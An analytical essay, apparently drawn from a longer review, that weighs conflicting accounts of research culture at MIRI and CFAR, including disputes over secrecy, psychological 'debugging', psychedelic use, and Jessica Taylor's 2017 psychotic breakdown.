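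Soares concedes quite a lot here. Taylor was having difficulty at work by then, and he was meeting with her to see whether they could solve the problem or would have to part ways. He writes that if she had stayed and her research had not recovered, he would at some point have fired her for poor performance. An employee in that position has an obvious incentive to avoid conversations that her boss considers useless, whatever caveats he adds. Soares recognized that his opinions could have been discouraging because of his position. But a manager might call any distraction useless, and he didn't require agreement. He says that plenty of MIRI researchers disagreed with him, and that he wanted each of them to have their own coherent vision.

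Salamon's complaint is better evidence for Taylor's claim because, by Taylor's account, Salamon objected to the criticism itself. But one commenter pointed out that someone could advise against spending time with a critic for other reasons, such as believing he was bad for people's mental health. Taylor also kept talking to Vassar despite the discouragement.

Taylor had said that she "was coerced" into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely to do immense damage. Soares believed that she had *felt* coerced but didn't recognize the outlook as his own. Taylor answered that she wasn't accusing him of coercing her intentionally. She based the word on Salamon's discouragement, the remote possibility of assassination, and the economic pressure she would expect at most companies. She also guessed that she had been less coerced than other researchers, since she criticized MIRI's ideology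 more than they did. She later thought the fear of violence was exaggerated. The other two grounds, one influential person's disapproval and the need to keep a job, are real pressures, but "coerced" is a strong word for them.

Taylor also took a post by Soares as discouraging people from saying that others were acting in bad faith. She recalls Salamon telling her that their main disagreement was about whether people should talk about bad faith at all. Soares said he had meant that such accusations are usually mistaken and damage trust. He didn't object to someone describing her observations and asking the other person directly, but he wanted strong justification before anyone made a hostile accusation. The rule is reasonable, but it was harder for Taylor to follow because MIRI kept so much of its work secret.

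### The world-saving plan

Taylor writes that MIRI had a "world-saving plan", and compares it with a plan at Leverage Research that she says included taking over the world. She says Soares often talked about the need for a plan that would make the entire future go well. The plan would have to "backchain", or work backward from a world without AI risk to the steps that could lead there. In her example, researchers build a "genie" AI that does a narrow task, designing nanotechnology. They use the nanotechnology to create a working copy of a human mind on a computer, called an emulation. A small group that includes the emulation can then take over the world.

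Soares said this misrepresented him. He would not have said that "we" at MIRI "must" do this. It was his best concrete idea at the time, but he didn't have particularly high confidence in it, and he had written then that the point of having a concrete plan isn't to think it will work. By "we" he meant humanity. He regularly urged every AGI research team to think about how its technology could end the period of greatest danger, and he recalled trying to explain this to Taylor during the original conversation.

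Taylor answered that she had offered the scheme only as an example and had never said the small group had to be MIRI, though she could see how the comparison with Leverage might imply it. She edited her post to clarify both points. After these corrections, they hardly disagree about what the plan was. Soares discussed such a scheme as one possibility for humanity, not as MIRI's fixed program.

But people may take "we" more personally in an office where they think hardly anyone else is seriously working on the problem. Taylor says that MIRI's researchers expected to make progress faster than the rest of the world because they were "actually trying", and that several people told her there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky. She gradually came to believe that nobody else was good enough to solve alignment and that it was uniquely her job.

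She complains that a group with this self-image stops learning from outsiders and pushes its members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things they can't do. She doesn't object to the ambition itself. She considers Yudkowsky a philosopher of historic importance, though less so than Kant, and she thinks her own later work is rare and important.

Soares does think that people alive today, especially those working on AI, have an extreme ability to affect the future. But he doesn't expect MIRI's researchers to cause astronomical harm by default, and he thinks they have less of this ability than researchers at the leading AI companies. He also wouldn't blame alignment researchers more than others if humanity destroyed itself. Even this milder view is a heavy burden for a young researcher, but it doesn't include the part that most frightened Taylor, that she was likely to do enormous harm.

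### Whether DeepMind could be persuaded

Taylor once raised the possibility of convincing people at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, to care about alignment. She says Soares and Yudkowsky called this naive. They thought DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if someone gave it good reasons, so MIRI could reasonably develop precursors to AGI itself and compete. She calls this a "conflict theory", which treats opponents as people to defeat, rather than a "mistake theory", which treats them as people who are wrong and might listen. In her view, Vassar was just treating MIRI with the same suspicion that its leaders had toward everyone else.

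Soares contested this. He had talked with leaders of AI labs and expected to do so again. He didn't think any of the leading labs would slow down soon enough, and he thought getting people to agree took an enormous amount of time. So his advice, as he remembered it, was to solve alignment first and persuade people second. He didn't recall saying anything about competing. He thought the labs' mistake was easy to make, and saw no reason to treat people as enemies just because they couldn't be persuaded quickly.

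Taylor added his clarification but stood by her memory that he had called persuasion intractable, not merely slow. She also said that a written argument can reach many people at once. She thought solving alignment before DeepMind built AGI would have been a form of competition anyway, because MIRI then counted some research on making AI more capable as part of alignment.

A commenter pointed out that, even in Taylor's telling, the leaders had given her specific opinions about DeepMind, not a general theory of enemies. The criticism is fair, and her summary now says only that it "seemed at the time" that they were encouraging a conflict theory. Soares also gets some support from a later comment under *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, where a participant says that MIRI was much more willing to "play along with AI companies" before 2022 than afterward. An organization that saw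 the labs as enemies would be unlikely to do that, although MIRI's leaders could have been polite in public while privately despairing of changing anyone's mind.

MIRI was similarly polite about the founding of OpenAI. Soares wrote a friendly post about the new company for MIRI's blog, partly because he didn't want to ruin the chances of people who were trying to steer it in a saner direction. In 2017 Taylor told him that a statement in the post was misleading, and he defended it. So she could contradict her boss directly, but he didn't agree until 2021, when he called the statement a mistake and gave her credit for pointing this out early.

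### How views could converge

People at MIRI could have come to agree with the leaders simply because the arguments were good. This is the best-documented possibility, since both Taylor and Soares remember arguing about timelines and DeepMind.

There is less evidence of deference to Yudkowsky or to MIRI, and most of it comes from outside MIRI's management. Besides the remark about meta-rationality, Taylor says that a LessWrong moderator told her and others in 2018 that the forum was mainly a way to recruit for MIRI. She thought people were justifying their actions as helping MIRI without being able to check how useful its work was.

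Fear of being called crazy has somewhat better support. Taylor was afraid that people would push her aside for having philosophical ideas that were too strange, though she thought alignment would require strange philosophy. After she and others began to suspect large problems in their social circle, she noticed more people calling them crazy. Taylor fell ill that autumn, so some of these people may have been worried about her health rather than her opinions. That wouldn't explain why, as she reports, people also called Benjamin Hoffman crazy for criticizing effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and overlaps with the rationalist community.

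Taylor's suspicion that MIRI hired people who wouldn't resist its story is harder to support. MIRI hired her, and she disagreed with its leaders about timelines, security, DeepMind and OpenAI. The pay cut alone probably selected for people who already accepted much of MIRI's case, but such selection produces agreement without pressure.

The evidence about funding is even weaker. The grantmaker's advice to write fewer "accusatory" posts concerned an organization that Taylor ran after MIRI. A commenter who had never met Vassar claimed that a few closely connected rationalist groups had a near monopoly on money for unusual work on catastrophic risks, and that people therefore conformed for fear of being blacklisted. Another participant thought that some funders welcomed criticism while others were protecting effective altruism's brand. Dependence on funders could well have kept people quiet,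 but nobody in these exchanges reported changing a view about AGI to keep a grant. Taylor had turned down a job at Google to join MIRI, so she probably had other options.

On 28 October 2021 Taylor offered a broader theory based on preference falsification, which means claiming to want something because of social pressure. She argued that people begin with ordinary wishes, learn to emphasize the long-term ones, and so arrive at AI alignment. Because they don't understand alignment well, they copy other people's idea of good research, and eventually their work has little to do with what they originally wanted. She doubted that people who had lost touch with their own values could build an AI that served human values.

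This could explain why members of a research group would agree outwardly without much conviction, but it is weak evidence about MIRI. Taylor's main personal example is a conversation with Hoffman in which she felt afraid while expressing simple preferences, such as liking restaurants. She didn't think she was unusual, and she cited Vassar's estimate that most adults radically falsify their preferences. If he is right, MIRI's researchers were no different from most people in this respect.

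Ordinary persuasion would probably have been enough to produce most of what Taylor reported. People who sincerely believe that AGI is near will argue with a colleague who doubts it, and a blunt manager will say which people he doesn't respect. Someone who disagrees with all of them may remember constant pressure, even if each of them remembers only one conversation.

But a few of the reports don't fit. Telling Taylor that she was endangering the world by talking about AI, or that she must think herself better than Yudkowsky, gave her no information about when AGI would arrive. If she understood Salamon correctly, the complaint about downvoting also had nothing to do with whether the criticisms of Yudkowsky were true. Remarks like these discourage disagreement without answering it. Taylor is the only source for their wording, although Soares's own view that people shouldn't publicize insights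 that make AI more capable lends some plausibility to the first. She also seems to have kept her opinion about timelines but become afraid that it was wrong to voice it, which is consistent with such remarks.

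## Psychological coaching and power at CFAR

Taylor's complaints about MIRI are mostly about what people told her and refused to tell her. The complaints about CFAR center on debugging, which its staff practiced on each other, sometimes when one person had power over the other. A former employee writing as PhoenixFriend described the practice as seriously harmful. Several colleagues remembered it as voluntary and fairly rare, but some of them confirmed parts of PhoenixFriend's account.

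### How debugging worked

Suppose a staff member keeps putting off a grant application. In a debugging conversation, a colleague might ask what goes through her mind when she sits down to write it, and she might notice that she expects the funder to laugh at her. The colleague asks whether she really believes this and what would make the task bearable, and she leaves with something small to try. Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, compared the helper's role to midwifery. The helper helps someone understand a problem and shouldn't do something *to* them.

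The helper could draw on techniques from CFAR's workshops. In goal factoring, a person who wants to go to medical school lists what she hopes to get from it, looks for a separate way to get each thing, and then reconsiders the plan. Other techniques were even simpler. One instructor liked to tell participants about a colleague who practiced a new morning habit by darkening the room, lying in bed until an alarm rang, getting up, doing the new thing, and starting over. Taylor doesn't object to most of this. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she writes that she learned a lot by experimenting on her own mind.

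The helper's power depends on their other ties to the person being helped. Someone who is honest about her obstacles will reveal fears and doubts that she would normally keep from an employer. If the helper also assigns her work or decides whether to keep her on, she has a reason to reveal only the acceptable ones and to make whatever progress the helper seems to expect. The same can happen with a funder, or with a friend or housemate she doesn't want to lose. The helper also strongly influences what counts as an obstacle, so a sound objection to a manager's plan can be treated as a psychological problem. Taylor noticed that the more "advanced" person could call others defensive but wouldn't accept the same remark in return. She adds that therapists also have this kind of power, but that their profession expects people to get therapy from strangers.

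Coaching between people of equal rank would still carry some danger. At Leverage, according to Asterisk, a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep over panic attacks from her own debugging.

Taylor says Salamon did much of the debugging around MIRI and CFAR. She quotes Hoffman's remark that "every conversation with Anna turns into an Anna-debugging-you conversation", which matched her own impression. She had also heard that CFAR's staff mixed debugging with discussions of conflicts between colleagues, which could end with somebody leaving. That would be an especially bad setting for debugging, because a person can't safely explore why she is angry with a colleague if she may lose her job over the answer. But Taylor doesn't say who told her this or describe a particular conversation. She also thought the practice was hard to avoid in a group where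 few people had much psychological skill.

The stakes were also unusually high. Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the plan was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. Salamon later told her that some people did have this plan, but that CFAR usually accepted people who didn't change. Under the more ambitious view, people who procrastinate are also failing to help save the world, which may make it harder for them to refuse a colleague's help.

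### The PhoenixFriend comment

PhoenixFriend edited their comment under Taylor's first post and later deleted it. Much of the text survives in replies that quoted it, but PhoenixFriend's reason for deleting it is unknown.

At least one of the changes concerned the writer's identity. People in the thread quoted the comment as beginning "I'm a CFAR employee", but another copy has "present or past CFAR employee". One CFAR instructor suspected that a former employee with a grudge had posed as a current one to make the criticism sound better informed. Others thought the writer might only have wanted to stay anonymous, and one had assumed that the writer was a former employee because CFAR had so few people left. Another participant said they had confirmed privately that the writer was a past or present employee. That confirmation is decent evidence that PhoenixFriend had worked at CFAR, but it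 doesn't show when or in what job.

PhoenixFriend called CFAR "significantly more cult-like" than Taylor and her readers realized. PhoenixFriend said that debugging by Salamon and other leaders was "nigh unavoidable" for ordinary staff, while leaders could avoid being debugged. Salamon supposedly described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation" in people. PhoenixFriend also said that psychedelic use was common among the leaders and spread to the staff, and that employees had to take part in circling, a group exercise in which people say openly how they are reacting to each other. PhoenixFriend thought all this made it hard for employees to keep their thoughts private and think independently.

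The comment also included a count of psychotic episodes, which Tyre disputed. Despite criticizing CFAR, PhoenixFriend thought that some of the people Salamon debugged had found a deeper kind of motivation, and hoped that CFAR would recover.

### Whether staff could refuse

Tyre said that the description of debugging was false, or at least far too general. He said he could easily decline it, and that Salamon had always respected his limits when he was tired or found a topic too sensitive. He had asked for most of these conversations. He estimated that he had a deep conversation with her, or one in which she taught him a mental technique, about once every four months, which comes to around a dozen over four years. Occasionally he debugged her.

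He objected more strongly to PhoenixFriend's use of "rank-and-file". He said that CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff and that people took turns leading projects, so one employee might direct another at a workshop and take orders from the same person on something else. But Tyre also mentions that CFAR once had an official reporting hierarchy, set out in a spreadsheet, and that staff were often willing to defer to Salamon. A former employee writing as Unreal remembered an uncomfortable tension between CFAR's stated equality and its actual social hierarchy.

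Duncan Sabien was at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years. He said the charge about debugging didn't surprise him, although it was more extreme than anything he had experienced. He recalled fewer than five sessions with a less senior colleague and said he hadn't pushed for any of them. An instructor who worked full-time at CFAR from 2014 to 2016 thought the staff had done little debugging of each other. The instructor had mostly avoided it and was glad there was little of it, because having colleagues debug you seemed "pretty weird and questionable". Salamon, however, said she could think of at least three people whom CFAR had more or less forced into a lot of debugging. Her statement is stronger evidence than the accounts of colleagues who hadn't experienced this, because she was the person PhoenixFriend mainly accused.

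The clearest case of compulsion involves circling. Sabien remembers that the staff once trusted each other enough to discuss very intimate subjects. CFAR then hired several people, put them into the circles without preparing them, and expected everyone else to stay just as open. He stayed away for several months, until he was told that attending was a required part of the job. He disputed PhoenixFriend's claim that the whole purpose of circling was to make people vulnerable, but he agreed that it often did, and that junior staff had to be vulnerable in front of leaders who perhaps didn't have their best interests at heart.

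Sabien was a fairly senior employee writing under his own name, and he rejected several of PhoenixFriend's other charges. If even he couldn't stay out of the circles indefinitely, a new employee would probably have found it harder. Tyre's experience shows that some people could refuse debugging, but employees who are allowed to refuse don't always feel able to.

### Desperation as motivation

Tyre had never heard the phrase "engine of desperation" before he read it in the comment. Salamon was sure she hadn't described her work that way, and objected particularly to the word "implanting". But Tyre remembered that for a time Salamon was interested in "quiet desperation" as a good state of mind to think and act from. Salamon said she had developed ideas around that phrase, which she connected with the Pink Floyd song "Time", and was trying to help people notice a feeling they already had.

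She also led many people through "internal double cruxes" about existential risk, the risk that humanity will be destroyed. In this exercise, a person lets two conflicting parts of her mind argue until she finds what they really disagree about. Salamon says it often produced fairly big reactions, as people viscerally noticed that "we might all die".

PhoenixFriend probably got the phrase wrong but was describing something real. The difference between uncovering desperation and implanting it matters a great deal to the person leading the exercise, but the participant may not be able to tell which has happened. If someone she admires expects to find desperation in her, she may find it whether or not it was there before. If the exercise works exactly as Salamon intended, a person who had believed only in the abstract that AI might kill everyone now feels it, which might make some people work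 harder and just frighten others. The exercise is the most direct link between CFAR's methods and the institutional explanation, because it gave emotional force to an idea that Taylor found terrifying.

But neither Tyre nor Salamon describes anyone breaking down after such an exercise. PhoenixFriend's claim about its "ill psychological effects" is general, and the surviving text includes no case that others could check.

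### The dispute over drugs

PhoenixFriend's point about drugs was partly that CFAR's defenders were unfair to single out Vassar as an advocate of drugs if CFAR's own leaders used psychedelics and the staff imitated them.

Tyre didn't see how staff could have imitated something nobody discussed. Neither Salamon nor either executive director had ever told him they had taken psychedelics. He remembered the subject coming up only when staff were told not to discuss it with workshop participants, and once when Salamon said strongly that psychedelics were destabilizing and implied that using them, at least recklessly, was really bad. He had never taken them and felt no pressure to.

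Others remembered much the same. Sabien recalled one colleague speaking quietly, away from work, about an experience with psychedelics, and staff immediately discouraging participants and volunteers who brought up the subject. The instructor from 2014 to 2016 said psychedelics were one of a few topics that staff were strongly discouraged from raising at workshops. Another employee acknowledged that some staff had used psychedelics and had surely mentioned it in private, but said that CFAR had never advocated them and had emphasized in its instructor training that they often harm people. This employee had not been at CFAR before 2015 and wanted to hear from someone who had.

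Two people offered some support for PhoenixFriend's claim about drugs. One had taught as a guest at a single workshop, attended many other CFAR events, and been most involved in 2014 and 2015. This person said that what they had seen or heard secondhand confirmed the claim, but gave no details. The other, Taylor, remembered someone who wasn't on the staff but often talked with staff members saying that "CFAR can't legally recommend that people try LSD, but...". She doesn't remember how the sentence ended. She fairly calls this some evidence for the claim, though it is weak evidence.

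A few staff members probably used psychedelics privately. In a 2020 survey of *Slate Star Codex* readers, 17% said they had used LSD, and at that rate a staff of 11 would include about two people who had. PhoenixFriend's phrase "common among the leadership" is hard to test because CFAR had only a few leaders at a time, so one or two users might have been enough to justify it. Tyre's account is good evidence that nobody pressured him, but weaker evidence about what other people did, since colleagues may not have mentioned their LSD use to someone known for refusing even alcohol.

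None of the CFAR staff who replied supported the claim that drug use spread from the leaders, and several remembered CFAR discouraging drug use. PhoenixFriend's surviving text doesn't describe anyone who started using drugs because a leader did. So CFAR's official practice seems unlikely to explain drug use in the wider circle, though individual employees may have privately encouraged friends to use drugs.

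### How both accounts could be sincere

Part of the disagreement may arise because people were describing different years. Salamon thought that forced debugging was more common in CFAR's early days, before it became better organized. But timing can't explain all of the disagreement, because the instructor who arrived in 2014 saw little forced debugging, while Sabien's trouble with circling came later. PhoenixFriend also described employees and volunteers adopting Salamon's shorter AGI timelines almost overnight. If this was the change that Taylor noticed in early 2017, both Tyre and Sabien were working at CFAR when it happened. Sabien could neither confirm nor deny that part of PhoenixFriend's account.

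Differences in role and temperament probably matter more. Sabien said his position was relatively secure and that he was "relatively socially oblivious". He had never had the feeling PhoenixFriend described, that a CFAR party was secretly a job interview, but he could easily imagine a junior colleague having it. CFAR blurred the line between workshops, the parties after them and more exclusive gatherings, and he thought people there were ten times more likely than people at an ordinary startup to be unsure whether they were at work.

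Unreal offered a similar explanation. Sabien and Tyre treated everyone as equals, and people tended to act like equals around them. Unreal had arrived feeling like a victim whom nobody cared about, and thought that people with this attitude usually ended up at the bottom of the hierarchy, which colleagues either accepted or didn't know what to do about. On this view, the same small office could be friendly for Tyre and miserable for someone else in the same month. Unreal still thought CFAR wasn't a cult and that its social norms were about average for an effective altruist organization.

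Another commenter suggested that people may behave better around colleagues who would object, so those colleagues honestly report that they saw nothing wrong. The commenter called this theory somewhat paranoid and hard to test, but Sabien replied that someone in the community had done exactly this to him.

Tyre admired Salamon and, early on, was too ready to defer to her. He says he might make big changes in his personal direction at her suggestion without really seeing why they were a good idea. He and Salamon now agree that this was bad, though he doesn't think it did him major harm, and he considers it common for young people to be influenced this way by someone who impresses them. He also knew of cases where her debugging of other staff was "somewhat more fraught" than it was with him. An employee who was already in conflict with her might have taken the same kind of conversation as an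 attempt at control, while someone who generally liked the direction she suggested would have had little reason to feel trapped.

There is some evidence that PhoenixFriend was in such a conflict. Salamon thought she recognized the writer and remembered repeated conflicts. PhoenixFriend had claimed that leaders practiced "narrativemancy", casting colleagues as characters in a fairy tale or myth and predicting their behavior from the plot. Salamon remembered at least one "over-the-top (but sincere) conversation" that partly fitted this charge, but doubted that this happened much, if at all, to anyone else. Sabien said the charge read like something from a tabloid. The instructor from 2014 to 2016 had heard the word, but not as the name of a technique that CFAR taught or used.

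PhoenixFriend may therefore have described a few real relationships accurately and then treated them as typical of CFAR. The guest who supported the claim about drugs may have made a similar mistake, since a full-time employee suggested that the guest had mostly observed one exceptionally bad working relationship, between Salamon and a colleague.

### The weight of a pseudonymous account

PhoenixFriend's pseudonymous comment led a senior employee to describe months of trying to avoid compulsory circling and led Salamon to acknowledge forced debugging, so readers no longer have to rely on PhoenixFriend's honesty for those points. They still have to for claims that nobody else supported, such as the exact phrase about desperation, and they can't ask the writer for dates or examples because the comment is gone.

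The comment also cannot show how common such experiences were. For nearly every general statement in it, some colleague had experienced the opposite. PhoenixFriend said, for instance, that staff gradually lost touch with family and friends outside the community. Sabien's outside friendships had grown stronger, and he took this as the best evidence that he and PhoenixFriend had hardly overlapped. The instructor from 2014 to 2016 spent most of their free time with people from other groups.

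Those who gave their names had reasons for caution too. Sabien said he felt free to speak but was holding back many thoughts because he and CFAR had been polite about each other since he left. Salamon's first draft of her reply was more welcoming to PhoenixFriend, but she made it more critical after a colleague objected that an unclear answer would unfairly damage the reputations of everyone associated with CFAR. She also offered to provide the email addresses of past and present staff if somebody trustworthy would run an anonymous survey. CFAR had employed so few people over the years that even a short survey could have shown whether PhoenixFriend's experience was rare.

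### Later views of CFAR's methods

In a later LessWrong exchange, a critic argued that the community had never properly investigated why some of its members became psychotic. The critic wrote that rationalists might well be more vulnerable than other people, but that when drugs weren't the trigger, some rationality technique or idea usually seemed to be. Someone at CFAR replied that they knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes among the about 1,800 people who had attended its workshops lasting four and a half days or longer. These figures are reassuring about the workshops if CFAR heard about most such cases, but they are much less informative about employees, whom the same leaders might have coached for years.

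Mixing care with recruitment also remained a problem. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, a writer who appears to be Salamon says she tried to keep track of mental health crises in the wider community and find people to help, and that she spent more than 200 hours on psychosis. She mostly stopped around 2018. She cared about the people involved, but felt her main duty was to AI risk and to recruiting people to work on it. Someone who came to her for help would have struggled to tell which aim was behind a given piece of advice.

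Salamon has also said it is hard to tell effective interventions from ineffective ones. In the same discussion, Unreal thought the benefits of CFAR's training might take ten years to appear, and pointed out that CFAR had to choose whom to train and disappoint the rest. An organization that can't tell whether a technique helps will also have trouble telling whether it harms people, and people who hope to be chosen for training have a reason not to complain.

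Not all critics want CFAR to give up this kind of work. In a discussion of what the organization should become, one participant thought the harmful side effects arose partly because it is hard for a community to explore new territory without "going off the deep end". The participant hoped that CFAR might learn from people doing the most advanced work on emotions but apply their ideas more carefully, and worried that CFAR's self-image would keep it from seeing which methods work.

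## Jessica Taylor's breakdown in autumn 2017

Taylor's breakdown is the best documented in the dispute, because she has described it at length and several friends who saw her at the time have added their own memories. It happened after she had left MIRI, when she was using psychedelics, talking with MIRI's critics and going without sleep, so both sides can cite parts of it as evidence. Supporters of the institutional explanation have to show how a job could make her ill months after she quit, while supporters of the outside-influence explanation have to show that Vassar and his friends contributed to the breakdown and weren't just present at the time.

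### The sequence of events

In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor places her breakdown in September and October 2017, three or four months after she left MIRI in June. She says that earlier that year she already had most of the trauma symptoms that Zoe Curzi later described in people who had left Leverage.

The crisis started when Taylor took a psychedelic, which she doesn't name, in Berkeley. She was trying to fix several deep mental problems at once, which she later considered too ambitious, and during the trip she talked about "exiting" civilization and about identities as cover stories. She didn't sleep that night but went to a family gathering the next day, partly to avoid dwelling on what might go wrong. She didn't sleep the second night either, and after returning to Berkeley she went a third night without sleep.

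Then she began to hallucinate. The door of her house shimmered like a mirage and seemed to beckon her. She wandered through town, got lost, and called a friend who had worked with her at MIRI. He later wrote that they needed a few minutes to work out which streets she was near. When he found her, she was shuffling in a daze, with her clothes hanging awkwardly. He remembered this as the second or third day and said that things got worse almost continuously from then on.

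Friends looked after Taylor at home for about a week. They reasonably thought she needed sleep, but she felt that they would keep controlling her until she slept, and this fear helped keep her awake. She also spent much of the day in bed, which she thinks made the nights harder. One morning she texted them that she had slept. Her housemate had heard her walking around at night and told Benjamin Hoffman. When Hoffman confronted her, she could only answer, "oops, I lied," although she wasn't sure whether she had slept.

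Zack Davis tested Taylor's reasoning by asking her to prove an identity about complex numbers. She gave a geometric argument, but he wanted an algebraic one, which she couldn't produce and thinks she couldn't have produced when well. She believes her friends took the result as proof that she could no longer do math. It was a poor test, since few healthy people would pass it, but her friends seem to have been right that she was having trouble thinking. Days later she tried a standard beginner's programming exercise and was very upset that she couldn't get it to work.

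That week, Vassar talked with her for less than an hour. He gave her philosophical advice that she found useful, and suggested a medication for her sleep that she says made the psychosis worse. Later she became so afraid of harming people that she stopped moving. She thinks a different new medication, which someone else may have suggested, might have contributed to this. A friend noticed that she was breathing strangely, called for emergency help and rode with her in the ambulance. The hospital gave her an intravenous sedative and sent her home once she could move again.

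One night she left the house alone, and Hoffman found her and walked her back. Someone called her parents, who arrived the next day and took her to an emergency room. She was catatonic there for about two days before going to a psychiatric hospital. She writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she spent one to two weeks in intensive psychiatric care and another two in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She seriously considered suicide, but decided that her death would harm others more than her continued life would. Four years later she still hadn't fully recovered.

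Taylor thinks the care at home mostly made her worse. She doesn't hold this against her friends, who were as confused as she was and, in her opinion, did better than most Berkeley rationalists would have.

### Sleep loss, psychedelics and vulnerability

Taylor notes that sleep deprivation is a common cause of psychosis and that it mattered in her case. In sleep studies, people who stay awake for a day or two often become anxious and start to misperceive things, and by about the third day some healthy volunteers have hallucinations or delusions. These symptoms usually fade after a good sleep. Taylor's first hallucinations fit this pattern so well that three nights of lost sleep might have been enough to cause them. Her illness lasted weeks, which is harder to attribute to sleep loss alone, although she says she kept sleeping badly.

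Psychedelics can also bring on psychosis and keep people awake. In clinical trials, few volunteers have developed lasting psychosis after taking them, but researchers usually exclude anyone with a personal or close family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder because they consider the risk too high. Taylor says her family has a history of bipolar disorder, though not, as far as she knows, of psychosis. Many people with such a family history never become psychotic, but the trials are a poor guide to the risk for someone who has that history, takes a psychedelic outside a clinic and then doesn't sleep.

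The friend whom she called when she was lost gave the most useful explanation of how the causes might fit together. He was the former colleague who had also found it stressful that MIRI's work was so hard to check, and he named four causes:

- a crushing sense of responsibility for the far future, along with the belief that MIRI was uniquely essential to it
- a social scene full of splits and paranoia, along with the stress of alarming claims that they couldn't check
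- psychedelics
- a latent tendency toward psychosis

He didn't think any one of these would have been enough, but he said that every episode he remembered Taylor having in 2017 and 2018 had followed directly from a psychedelic trip that went on too long. If he is right, this is strong evidence that the trips set the episodes off. The 2018 episodes also came at least six months after she had left MIRI, so her job can't have been their immediate trigger, though it could still have been part of the reason she reacted so badly.

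Taylor agreed that these four factors accounted for the vast majority of what happened, but didn't like the phrase "latent tendency," which she thought reduced a giant web of causes to a very simple diagram. Another friend complained that it predicted nothing, and pointed out that he had schizophrenia in his family and Taylor didn't. The former colleague, who had been in a very similar situation without having a breakdown, replied that he hadn't meant family history. He argued, and seems right, that if one person has a problem that others in very similar situations don't, some of the cause must lie in that person, even if nobody knows what it is.

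Taylor doesn't deny that she was more vulnerable than most. She had thought of herself as mentally resilient, but in 2021 she mentioned her family history and her scrupulosity as likely contributors to her breakdown. A commenter asked what share of intellectually curious graduate students would suffer as she did in the same environment. She found it hard to say but guessed 30%, a figure for suffering, not specifically for psychosis. She added that even people without obvious mental health problems would probably become less productive intellectually over time and have mild symptoms, for example of depression.

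### Taylor's account of the causes

Taylor herself gives more weight to what she was thinking about in the months before the trip. Some of those thoughts came from the subject MIRI studied. Researchers who worry about advanced AI sometimes discuss outcomes worse than extinction, in which an AI creates suffering on an enormous scale. This could happen if engineers gave an AI an accurate description of everything humans value but made an error equivalent to flipping a minus sign, so that the AI tried to bring about the worst possible world. Yudkowsky had written about this danger and thought it justified specific precautions, such as not giving the AI a full description of human values.

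Taylor also remembers Soares talking about "hellscapes" that might result from an AI that was almost aligned. Such an AI might understand that consciousness matters to people but misunderstand nearly everything else, and fill the world with conscious beings leading terrible lives. She recalls him drawing a graph on which a badly aligned AI scored about zero, a well but imperfectly aligned one scored below zero, and only an excellently aligned one scored above zero.

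Soares disputes the emphasis. He remembers mentioning hellscapes only rarely and in passing, mainly when someone else had raised the subject, and he would then explain why he didn't worry about them. He would say that human values are such a small target that anyone able to hit it at all could probably hit the bullseye, just as an archer who can hit a quarter on the far side of the moon can presumably hit a dime there. He had never thought about such fates in detail and advised others not to. Taylor replied that she made no distinction between "mentioning" and "talking about."

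A remark can haunt someone who hears it only once, but the distinction matters to Taylor's argument because she also wrote that thinking about extreme AI torture scenarios was part of her job. A commenter doubted that many MIRI researchers would say the same, and Taylor conceded that they might call such scenarios relevant to their work without needing to think about them specifically. She also revised a passage in which she had said that her job included imagining being the person who creates the worst possible AI. The new version presents this as an implication of the ideas around her.

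Her former colleague, who had worked mostly on logic, said that people at MIRI would generally have frowned on dwelling on the details of such suffering and that it mostly wouldn't have come up. He allowed that other parts of MIRI might have been different. Taylor thought the real difference was between people who can separate an abstract question from the images it brings to mind and people who can't. She found it hard to judge whether an AI might create vast suffering without imagining that suffering herself, and she suspected that people who could avoid imagining it were worse at the research.

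Soares had chosen strong words on purpose. Other people wanted AI researchers to use tame examples, such as a cleaning robot that breaks a lamp, so that the field would look respectable, and he thought this was a bad reason not to speak frankly. But by 2021 he had learned of what he considered a much better reason, which was that talking freely about large-scale disasters "might trigger psychotic episodes in people predisposed to them." He didn't say that this had happened to Taylor, but he accepted the kind of mechanism she proposed, which her critics often treated as far-fetched.

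Many of her dark ideas came from elsewhere. She was reading M. Scott Peck, a psychiatrist who wrote about evil as a curable condition, and trying to follow the psychologist Carl Jung's advice about accepting the dangerous parts of oneself. Salamon, Vassar and another friend discussed "pessimizing," or deliberately doing the wrong thing. Vassar compared much of social life to a game in which one person can gain only by hurting another. Her friends also talked about controlling people's minds and "breaking" them to make them see what they refused to see. She had also read *Unsong*, a novel by Alexander whose description of hell she found particularly disturbing.

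Taylor says that these influences were not directed at her and that she isn't calling the people involved especially dangerous. The influences affected her because she was close to those people. She thought MIRI's secrecy made such ideas so harmful. But by autumn she no longer worked there and was spending her time with friends with whom little was off limits. Secrecy could explain how her fear built up over the previous year better than it explains why she was still alone with it in September.

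### What the delusions can show

Taylor connects nearly everything she believed while psychotic to something from the preceding year. The hell she believed she had created resembles the AI scenarios. She also thought she had started a world war, and she compares this to MIRI's claims to have knowledge dangerous enough to cause harm on that scale. She had heard people discuss whether a nuclear war would be preferable to creating an unfriendly AI, although she doesn't explicitly connect that conversation to her delusion. She had left a workplace full of secret projects, and she was convinced that everyone was taking part in a cover-up.

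She also believed that she was controlling and harming people with her mind. People had told her for more than a year that a blog post about AI could help to destroy the world, and she suggests it was unsurprising that she came to think subtle mental movements could too.

These parallels convincingly explain what she believed, but they don't show why she became psychotic. A person who is becoming psychotic makes delusions out of whatever is already on her mind. A devout person may believe that she is the devil without religion having made her ill. A member of MIRI's nontechnical staff similarly objected that the secrecy might simply have "happened around someone who was psychotic" and become part of the psychosis. Alexander's novel *Unsong* matches Taylor's delusions about as well as anything at MIRI does, but hardly anyone would conclude that it caused her breakdown.

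There is some better evidence that the ideas were already affecting her life before she lost touch with reality. She reports months of intense guilt about disagreeing with MIRI, and her work had suffered before she left. The friend with schizophrenia in his family remembered that when he returned to town, she said it might be wrong to do almost anything, because any action might hurt someone and she might not learn fast enough to make up for it. He thought she couldn't stop worrying partly because of what the worry was about. Constant worry also makes it hard to sleep, so frightening ideas could plausibly have contributed to the psychosis by keeping her awake.

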